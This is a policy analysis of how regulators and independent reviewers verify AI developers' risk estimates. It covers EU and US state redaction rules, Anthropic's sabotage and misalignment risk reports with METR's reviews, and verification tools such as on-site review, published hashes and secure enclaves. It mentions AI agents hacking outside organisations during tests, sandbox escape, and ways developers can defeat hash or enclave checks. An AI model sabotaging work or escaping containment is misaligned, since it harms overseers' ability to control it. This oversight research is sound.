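Stricter rules apply when the Commission opens proceedings that may end in a fine. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, which might include another company's secrets. The Commission can show the unredacted file to a few named lawyers, economists and technical experts who are not employees of the accused company. They may not pass on what they read. If they join that company or another in the same markets during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must report it and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

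Companies must also defend their secrecy claims in these proceedings, under a rule reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can set a deadline for a company to substantiate each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each removed item. If the company does not, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. It can also decide to disclose information because of an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

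These rules are much stricter than those for the public summary, although both require a company to separate what it can reveal from what it can't. The AI Office could adopt the short description of each removal for Model Report summaries. Developers would already know how to write one, and readers could at least see what kind of information was missing.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and notes that developers of AI models with systemic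 risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the safety questions concerned how AI models are protected against theft, what access outside evaluators get, how developers respond to outside safety recommendations, and how AI models are monitored after release. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October she also raised the question of whether AI models run in environments they can't break out of. These are sensible priorities after a summer in which AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. None of them concerns how a risk estimate is calculated, so there is no public sign yet that the AI Office has tried to re-run one.

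OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This suggests that the office reads what it receives and is willing to demand more. The Code's lighter requirements depend on it doing both.

Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence", Tech Policy Press reported, while a Commission official spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Dialogue can work well when a developer only needs to send a missing formula, which it can do quickly, but it works less well when the developer never made a calculation or the two sides disagree about whether the law applies.

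Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, as Constantin reports. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also found legal experts questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Similarly, signatories must submit a Model Report only when they place an AI model on the market. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, may never have to submit a report on it. The AI Office might learn something from the developer's reports on its other products, which must describe how it uses those products to build or test further AI models and outline its plans for the next six months. But a high-level outline would not include a risk estimate for the internal model.

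## Redaction in US state law and in developers' risk reports

Developers can redact the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office only where national security law requires it. California and New York rely much more on publication. Both states require developers to publish safety documents and allow redactions, which developers must explain. But neither state's law expressly gives officials the right to read the redacted text. Anthropic has shown unredacted versions of its risk reports to METR, a non-profit that it chose.

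### The rules in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release an AI model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

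New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely and copies its redaction clause almost word for word.

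| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A framework, and summaries of risk assessments at each release | The same, but the framework must describe their practices "in detail" |
| Grounds for redaction | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same |
| Explanation | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | The same |
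| How long the developer keeps the redacted information | Five years | Five years |
| Who may demand it | The law names nobody | The law names nobody |
| What the state receives in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

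Developers must explain their redactions, but the laws require only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can omit information without redacting it. If the developer in the $8 million example publishes a sentence about the success rate of attacks and blacks out the number, it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the number for five years. If it instead writes that the success rate is "low", it has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep the number.

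Many risk models also fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber attack counts only if the AI model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the $160 million example, criminals direct the attacks and each successful attack does $4 million in damage, so neither law would require the developer to publish anything about that estimate.

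The laws protect only the developer's own trade secrets, which could cause difficulties with suppliers. Martinez, writing for a law review's website, notes that developers often license proprietary information from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluation company's private test questions, for example, are not the AI developer's trade secret. The developer might have to justify redacting them as necessary to comply with other laws, or write a summary that avoids the subject.

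Martinez also notes that the right to redact applies only to published documents. California's law therefore gives developers no express right to redact the confidential summaries they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries could fill a gap in the EU Code, which may never require a Model Report on an AI model kept for internal use. If the AI model meets the computing threshold, California should at least receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. But the developer writes the summary, and the law doesn't set a required level of detail.

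In both states, only the attorney general can sue over a violation. A redaction must be "necessary", and the attorney general would usually have to read the removed text to show that it wasn't. The office could presumably seek the text in a lawsuit or through its general investigative powers, but that is slower than asking for it under a clear rule. The maximum fine for a first violation is small, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

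Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a redaction that makes the remaining text misleading could break the law. California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, so an employee who had read the full text could report an unjustified redaction. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

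### What lawmakers removed

Lawmakers in both states had earlier proposed giving officials the full text. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. New York's original RAISE Act gave the same access to its attorney general and its homeland security division, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. For a model in use for three years, that would be eight years instead of the present five.

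The original New York act also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The 2026 amendment repealed the article containing this duty, and the replacement has no similar requirement. New York therefore no longer requires even evaluations to be reproducible, whereas the EU Code does.

Lawmakers dropped plans for compulsory audits as well. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law requires no audits, and MultiState notes that New York dropped them too. A later analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use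 from the public documents.

New York could restore some of this without a new law. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording seems broad enough to allow a rule on test records or unredacted documents, though developers would probably object that the legislature had just removed both. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened its register of large developers and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

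### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not changed either law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts up to 29 November. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that treats state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

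None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to cancel state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could still override its disclosure rules.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including risk transparency. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let stronger state rules stand. It might be hard to decide whether a state rule counts as stronger if it gave officials the unredacted text but published less.

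### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Anthropic's risk reports show how redaction works in practice, because METR has reviewed several of them and published the results. Anthropic releases a system card with each new AI model, which focuses mainly on what the model can do. Its risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, also assess the overall risk.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. This list is broader than the one in state law because it includes "other confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, and because Anthropic presents the reasons as examples, not a complete list. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.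 Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents, so the state's duty to explain redactions may not apply to the risk reports.

At least 200 employees receive the final unredacted report, and under the policy they are expected to object if the public version hides too much. Outside review is compulsory only for reports that are "significantly redacted" and cover a "highly capable" AI model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

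A heavily redacted report on an AI model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside review under this rule, even though the public can't assess it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar and notes that Anthropic decides whether the second is met. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) can make that decision. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not the conditions are met, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

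When a compulsory review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. Between them, the reviewers receive every section, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They also assess the redactions in four ways:

- what the company removed, in general terms
- whether they agree with its stated reasons
- whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's
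- whether any removed passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and the company

The fourth test is probably the most useful to the public. If a reviewer disputes the conclusion and says a redacted passage is the reason, readers know they are missing something important.

### What METR was shown

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company's work or its customers' work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) states that the company removed passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and passages whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of disclosure. The test for commercially sensitive passages is stricter than a plain claim of trade secrecy, because the company must also weigh the public interest.

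METR (2025) received drafts with and without the redactions, so it knew what the public would not see. It also read an unredacted draft of an internal review, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. Anthropic asked METR and its own internal reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate, and METR was satisfied that they were. In its review, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, which a reader of the redacted report could not do alone.

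Anthropic followed a similar process for its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had the unredacted text and judged the redactions by the same four tests. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version dated 3 March, and published both reviews, each with an appendix on how the two differ.

METR did the same in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's first full Risk Report. METR (2026) expected the company to change the public report along the lines described in the updated review, and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what was wrong with the first version and which criticisms the company answered. METR (2026) also lists evidence from its previous review, including five passages that the public can't read and answers to more than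 two dozen questions.

Anthropic can redact first its own report and then the review of it. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report, Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or block its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company's feedback, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have learned that it existed.

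METR had better terms for the section on automated research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

METR used this right in a longer study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

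### An estimate just below the threshold

The public version of the August report omitted an estimate that bears on one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Under the company's policy, a doubled pace of AI progress can cross the threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

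According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits an estimate of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97, and a reader would worry much more about the second. A label on a nearby redaction wouldn't have helped much, because the public sentence looks complete.

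A difference of 0.03 is also far smaller than the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate from the autumn. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI ability had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include two, so we cannot tell from them whether the company was above or below it.

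The same threshold helps decide whether outside review is compulsory, so Anthropic's interpretation of an uncertain estimate close to two could determine whether an outsider has to check that interpretation. METR examined it anyway because Anthropic had agreed to a voluntary review. The public did not learn how close the estimate was until 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report came out.

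### What a reader can recalculate

A public reader can't fully reproduce any of the main claims in these reports. A reviewer with private access can come closer, but only where the company used numbers.

| Claim | Public reader | Reviewer with private access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025: sabotage risk is "very low" but not negligible | Nothing to re-run, because the rating is verbal | Can check the evidence but has no total to reproduce |
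| August 2026 report: misalignment risk is "low" | Nothing to re-run, because the factors are verbal too | The same |
| August 2026 report: acceleration is "not yet" a factor of 2 | No, because the underlying estimate is missing | Partly; METR derived 1.97 for one indicator |
| August 2026 report: 133 million exchanges without a filter | No, because the count comes from private logs | Yes, if the company provides the logs |
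| METR's study, November 2026: scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Not from the published estimate alone; a re-run needs the scores and the code | Yes, with the same data |

The fourth claim comes from a passage about contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. A reader can't check the 133 million total or find out how many of the chats concerned biology. Still, the company published a precise and embarrassing figure, which is more useful than a vague phrase such as "some contractor traffic".

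METR's study also shows that a redacted estimate can be informative. Readers can't repeat the calculation, but they can see how much the result changes with the method. For example, when METR included AI models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its AI models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

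Removing redactions would do little for the first two claims, for which the lack of numbers is a bigger obstacle to reproducibility than secrecy.

### Who chooses the reviewer and the redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators cannot own shares in the company.

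The record so far supports this argument and suggests that Anthropic wanted more than praise. METR sharply criticised the February report, and Anthropic still gave it more access later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its AI models. In the published review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's AI models might have crossed a threshold.

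Critics object that Anthropic still controls too much of the process. It proposes the reviewer, decides whether a report is redacted heavily enough to need one, and can remove evidence from the review. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, and says it should at least request one next time. The report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is the AI system being assessed, so its review can't replace an outside one.

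Anthropic's reasons for secrecy justify keeping some material from the public, but they don't explain why the company should also decide when a review is compulsory or be able to veto its publication. A reviewer may also soften its criticism to keep its access, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. METR's harsh review of the February report is evidence against this worry, but it is only one case.

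The stated aim of the November redactions was to avoid speeding up other developers. This aim rests on both trade secrecy, because rivals could profit from the information, and safety, because Anthropic regards faster progress across the industry as dangerous. Either reason could justify leaving the material out of a public document, but neither is a good reason to withhold it from a state office that doesn't build AI models and can store it securely. Such an office could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the redacted evidence without publishing any of it.

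## Reviewing material that cannot be handed over

Some developers will let reviewers read their files but not take copies, because a file such as a customer log may be too valuable to share, or one describing a biological attack too dangerous. Reviewers can still test much of a risk model that depends on such material. They can read the files under supervision at the developer's site, check them against a hash that the developer published earlier, or run calculations on a computer whose memory neither side can read.

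### On-site review of Florida's hurricane models

Home insurers in Florida use computer models to estimate how much damage hurricanes will do. Private companies build most of these models and treat important parts as trade secrets. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel that decides whether a model is accurate or reliable. When insurers justify their hurricane rates, they must use methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. A company that refused a review would therefore struggle to sell its model in Florida.

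The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains 38 standards, which cover meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations, software and general matters. Companies must analyse their model's sensitivity and uncertainty, track changes to its code, and test whether it reproduces the losses from past hurricanes. An AI developer could analyse its model and track code changes in the same way, but would rarely have past losses to compare with the model's results.

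A professional team of specialists in these fields does the detailed checking. The company submits its documentation, and the team sends questions before visiting. The *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2023) describes a four-day visit in March 2023, when five reviewers questioned more than 40 people from the modelling company Verisk. One question was why estimated losses had changed so much more in one county than in the county next door. The *CoreLogic/Cotality Professional Team Report* (2025) notes that if a company has revised a results table since its submission, it must also show the difference in every cell. The team marks each standard as verified or not and lists what it examined.

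Florida's open-government laws would normally make the commission's files and meetings public. Since 2005 an exemption has covered trade secrets used in designing the models, so that the commission can see every part of the models. Companies present this material in a closed session, which the state must record in full, but the Florida Senate explains that the public has no right to the recording. In 2023 RMS had to use its closed session to explain, among other things, how its model handled the effect of lawsuits on losses, according to the commission's report on that review (2023).

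A company should have to prove its claims even when the evidence is secret. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Report* recounts that reviewers couldn't verify three standards involving trade secrets in a model from the company EQECAT until after a second trade-secret audit. An AI standard should likewise treat a claim as unverified until a reviewer has seen the evidence for it.

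The reviews do uncover errors, though the company sometimes finds them first. During its 2023 audit, KCC reported a mistake in one of its results tables. The commission's team (2023) then withheld approval of every standard connected to the affected tables until it could review them.

Verisk's case is more worrying. In June 2023, three months after the visit, Verisk told the commission that the version the team had reviewed differed from the one it was now running. The difference came from how its software implemented updates to the model's financial calculations. The corrections changed the losses in nine of the required forms, and a smaller team returned for two days in November to check them.

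In March the team had verified a standard that requires the code, data and documents to match. Its comments on that standard list seven things it reviewed or discussed, including an example of Verisk's process for keeping them consistent, but they don't list any calculation that the team repeated. The process hadn't worked, and Verisk's own testing exposed the problem. A reviewer who visits an AI developer should therefore choose some parameters herself, trace them through the files, and re-run the frozen version of the risk model.

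On-site review also takes time and requires scarce experts. Verisk submitted its model in October 2022, and the team finished its extra check more than a year later. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems.

### Reading rooms for chemical-accident data

A visit suits a handful of experts, but sometimes many more people have reason to read sensitive material. For example, US chemical plants must estimate how far the effects of a serious accident could reach beyond their fences. These estimates can help neighbours prepare, but a terrorist could use them to choose a target.

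Congress restricted access to the estimates in August 1999. According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security, and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, a Q&A on the law, the restrictions covered the relevant sections of each plant's risk plan, the database built from them, and any state or national ranking of named plants. In the House debate, a supporter quoted in the Congressional Record said the law would inform local people while protecting national security. EPA and the Justice Department published detailed access rules a year later.

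The public can still read the estimates in 55 federal reading rooms, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*, which summarises a notice from late 2025. A reader may look up as many as 10 plants and take away handwritten notes, but may not remove documents or copy them mechanically.

One objection to these limits is that they prevent the comparisons the public most needs. A resident can look up the plant down the road, but a researcher who wanted to compare 300 plants would need thirty times the allowance. There are only 55 rooms nationwide, so many people have to travel a long way. A journalist who publishes a figure from her notes also can't show anyone the page it came from. These drawbacks are real, but an attacker would also want a ranking of the most dangerous plants, so a rule that allowed easy comparison would give up much of the protection.

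A reading room protects large files much better than single facts, because visitors can't memorise a log of a million customer requests but can easily remember that an attack succeeds 4 percent of the time, or which step of it is hardest. Developers could use reading rooms for logs, expert answers and long descriptions of methods, but they should admit fewer people to material in which one sentence is hazardous.

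A reader with only paper documents can trace a parameter to its source, judge the reasons for an assumption, and check simple arithmetic, but can't repeat a simulation with 10,000 samples. A reading room for AI risk models should therefore have an offline computer with the frozen files, on which the reader can change the inputs and run the code.

### Checking that a file has not changed

Neither a visitor nor a reader can tell just by looking at a file whether the developer changed it last week. The checksum mentioned earlier can settle this if the developer publishes it when it makes its decision. It should use a cryptographic hash, a type of checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

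1. The developer freezes the file and adds a long random number to it.
2. It runs a public hash function on the result, which produces a short string of letters and digits.
3. It publishes the string, with the date, in a place where it can't later alter the entry. The file and the random number stay secret.
4. Months or years later, a reviewer gets access to the file and the random number, perhaps on the developer's premises.
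5. She runs the same function herself and compares her string with the published one. If even one character of the file has changed, the strings will almost certainly differ.

The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a success rate to three decimal places, there would be about a thousand possible values, and without the random number anyone could hash them all and see which hash matches.

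*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses hashes in a similar way for model evaluations. Its system links the hashes of the AI model, the test code and the test data to the score and records this link in a public log, so a developer that later swapped in a different AI model couldn't claim the old score for it.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed. If a programmer left the 40 extra criminal groups out of the $160 million example, the faulty file's hash would still match at every check, because the function processes only the file's characters, not the facts they describe. In Verisk's case, a hash could have shown that the running version differed from the reviewed one, but not which was right.

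A developer could also publish hashes of two versions, one that estimates $8 million of harm and one that estimates $40 million, and later show the reviewer only the first. To prevent this, a standard could require numbered entries and let the reviewer open any of them. The developer has to keep the file, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

### Running calculations in a protected environment

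Sometimes a reviewer needs to run calculations on data that she is not allowed to read. Suppose a parameter is the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks, and the developer derived it from private customer conversations. The reviewer could write a program that counts the blocked requests, and the developer could run it on the log of those conversations and report the result. But she would have to trust the developer to use the right log and report the result honestly.

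A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces the need for that trust. The chip encrypts everything in this protected area of the computer's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) defines the goal as letting outsiders learn only the input and the output. For a review, the developer would encrypt the log so that only the enclave could open it, and the reviewer would receive only the agreed percentage.

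Before sending anything, both sides check which program the enclave is running. The chip computes a hash of the software, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks on this report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hash must match that of the approved software, and the report must include a random number that the person checking has just supplied. The random number stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old report.

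*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hash identifies the enclave's software only if someone can rebuild that software from its published source code and get an identical hash. Otherwise, the two sides know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

### The Gemini trial

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach on a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the trial as the first of its kind. Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret. The evaluators wanted to hide their test questions from Google, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

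An earlier test in 2024 used only public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old AI model that anyone can download, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied code that used public biology questions. Once everything was in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The 2026 trial used real confidential data. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini with questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never let any AI model process. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

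Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that starts and pays for the enclave gains no privilege except the power to switch it off. Both parties check the signed hash, upload their code and data, and review each other's code. The enclave runs the evaluation only after both approve, and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on. In this trial, AVERI decrypted and judged the answers. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the trial, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

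Each side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. But Gemini relied on proprietary components that the team couldn't replace without a lot of engineering, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor checked this way. AVERI knew the code review was incomplete and accepted that.

AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. An enclave is meant to keep data safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to steal it. Here the cloud company was Google, which AVERI was trying to keep from seeing its questions. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. A reviewer of a risk model should insist on a cloud company that the developer doesn't own.

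Trask and colleagues don't give the trial's cost. They cite an Nvidia estimate that the protection adds less than 5 percent to the computing work, and they consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

Schnabl and colleagues give prices for their prototype, which ran a small AI model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected graphics chip. Using ordinary processors without the enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times the graphics chip price, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that.

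A risk model requires much less computation than an AI model and usually runs well on ordinary processors. The enclave machine in the prototype cost $0.38 an hour, so a 40-hour acceptance test would cost about $15 in computing, far less than the reviewer's time.

The trial used one graphics chip, whereas the largest AI models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted results from a single chip may not give auditors enough information about such systems. This limits the use of enclaves for repeating model evaluations, but not for re-running a typical risk model.

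Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves, and a successful attack can expose everything inside. An enclave also can't detect false inputs. If the developer deletes the worst month from a log before uploading it, the enclave will certify a wrong result. A hash of the log would reveal only deletions made after the hash was published.

Even the agreed outputs can reveal too much if the reviewer can ask repeatedly. Suppose that in the $8 million example, the enclave outputs only whether the harm is above or below an amount the reviewer chooses. She starts with $10 million, then tries $5 million, and keeps halving the range. After ten questions, she knows the total to within about $20,000. If she also knows the number of attempts and the harm per success, she can work out the secret success rate to within 0.0001. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number and type of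 questions as well as the form of the answers.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it protects | What a reviewer can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Files, against copying | Whether a re-run and a re-derivation succeed, and why staff made their choices | Staff show a version that the company doesn't use, or reviewers check a process instead of the files |
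| Reading room | Large files and datasets, against copying | Whether numbers trace to their sources; a re-run only if the room has the code and a computer | Readers remember hazardous facts, or can't compare enough cases |
| Published hash | The whole file, until the developer shows it to someone | Whether the file has changed since a given date | The file was wrong from the start, or the developer published several and shows one |
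| Secure enclave | Data and code, even during the calculation | Whether a re-run succeeds, and whether a program can re-derive a parameter from hidden data | The inputs are false, the chip has a flaw, or repeated questions reveal the secret |

For most risk models, an on-site visit combined with a published hash looks like the best choice. The reviewer can ask why the developer excluded an insurance claim, which she can't do with an enclave, and she can use the hash to confirm that she is looking at the version used for the decision. An enclave is worth using when the reviewer also has something to keep secret, such as private test questions, or when privacy law bars her from reading customers' conversations.

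These methods can support an independent re-estimation, but none of them counts as one. The second panel could read any sensitive evaluation results on site or in a reading room.

### The reviewer's public statement

Most people will never see the protected material, so they depend on the reviewer's account of it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how outside evaluators' access can produce useful results. A reviewer who reports only that she had "extensive access" gives the public very little information.

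The security firm NCC Group provided more detail when it reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google system for processing private data. NCC Group (2025) lists the parts it examined and the parts it left out, including the underlying secure-computing platform, so readers can look for another review that tested the platform. It also reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, 15 of them on the public summary.

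AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the first takes a few weeks with limited private information, the second takes months and adds material such as staff interviews, and the third takes years with access to nearly everything. The fourth is for detecting possible deception. The levels make audits easy to compare, but they can't replace a specific list of files, because two reviewers at the same level could have seen very different ones.

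The table shows what a statement could contain for the $8 million example if the developer had refused to show the log behind its success rate.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | "We spent three days on site with the frozen code, all parameters and the experts' answers. The hash matched the one published on the day of the decision." |
| What the developer refused | "We asked for the incident log behind the success rate. The developer refused, citing customer privacy." |
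| Which tests she performed | "The re-run succeeded with the original seed and a new one. We re-derived the parameters from public sources, but not the success rate. We did not attempt an independent re-estimation." |
| How far the conclusion depends on unseen material | "Heavily. Harm would reach the limit if the success rate were 0.1, and we couldn't confirm that the true rate is lower." |
| Who paid | "The developer paid a fixed fee in advance and had no right to change our conclusions." |

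The second item needs to cover everything the reviewer asked for and didn't get, including files that the developer promised but never delivered. Otherwise a developer could avoid a recorded refusal by delaying. The statement should also record the developer's reason for withholding material, because if the reason is privacy, an enclave may solve the problem.

The fourth item matters most to a reader deciding whether to trust the estimate. In the example, a successful re-run gives the reader little reason to trust it, because nobody outside the company has checked the one parameter that could push the total over the limit. The reviewer should say so near the top and should not describe the estimate as verified. If she can't explain how the conclusion depends on the unseen material without revealing hazardous information, she can still state that the conclusion could change if that material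 is wrong.

Payment includes anything of value, such as free use of an AI model or the prospect of more work. Florida avoids much of this problem because its State Board of Administration funds the commission's activities. The rules also forbid modelling companies to contact commissioners or team members directly except during a review, according to the commission's account of its structure (2025). AI developers mostly choose their own reviewers, so readers need to know who paid, how much, and whether the fee depended on the result.
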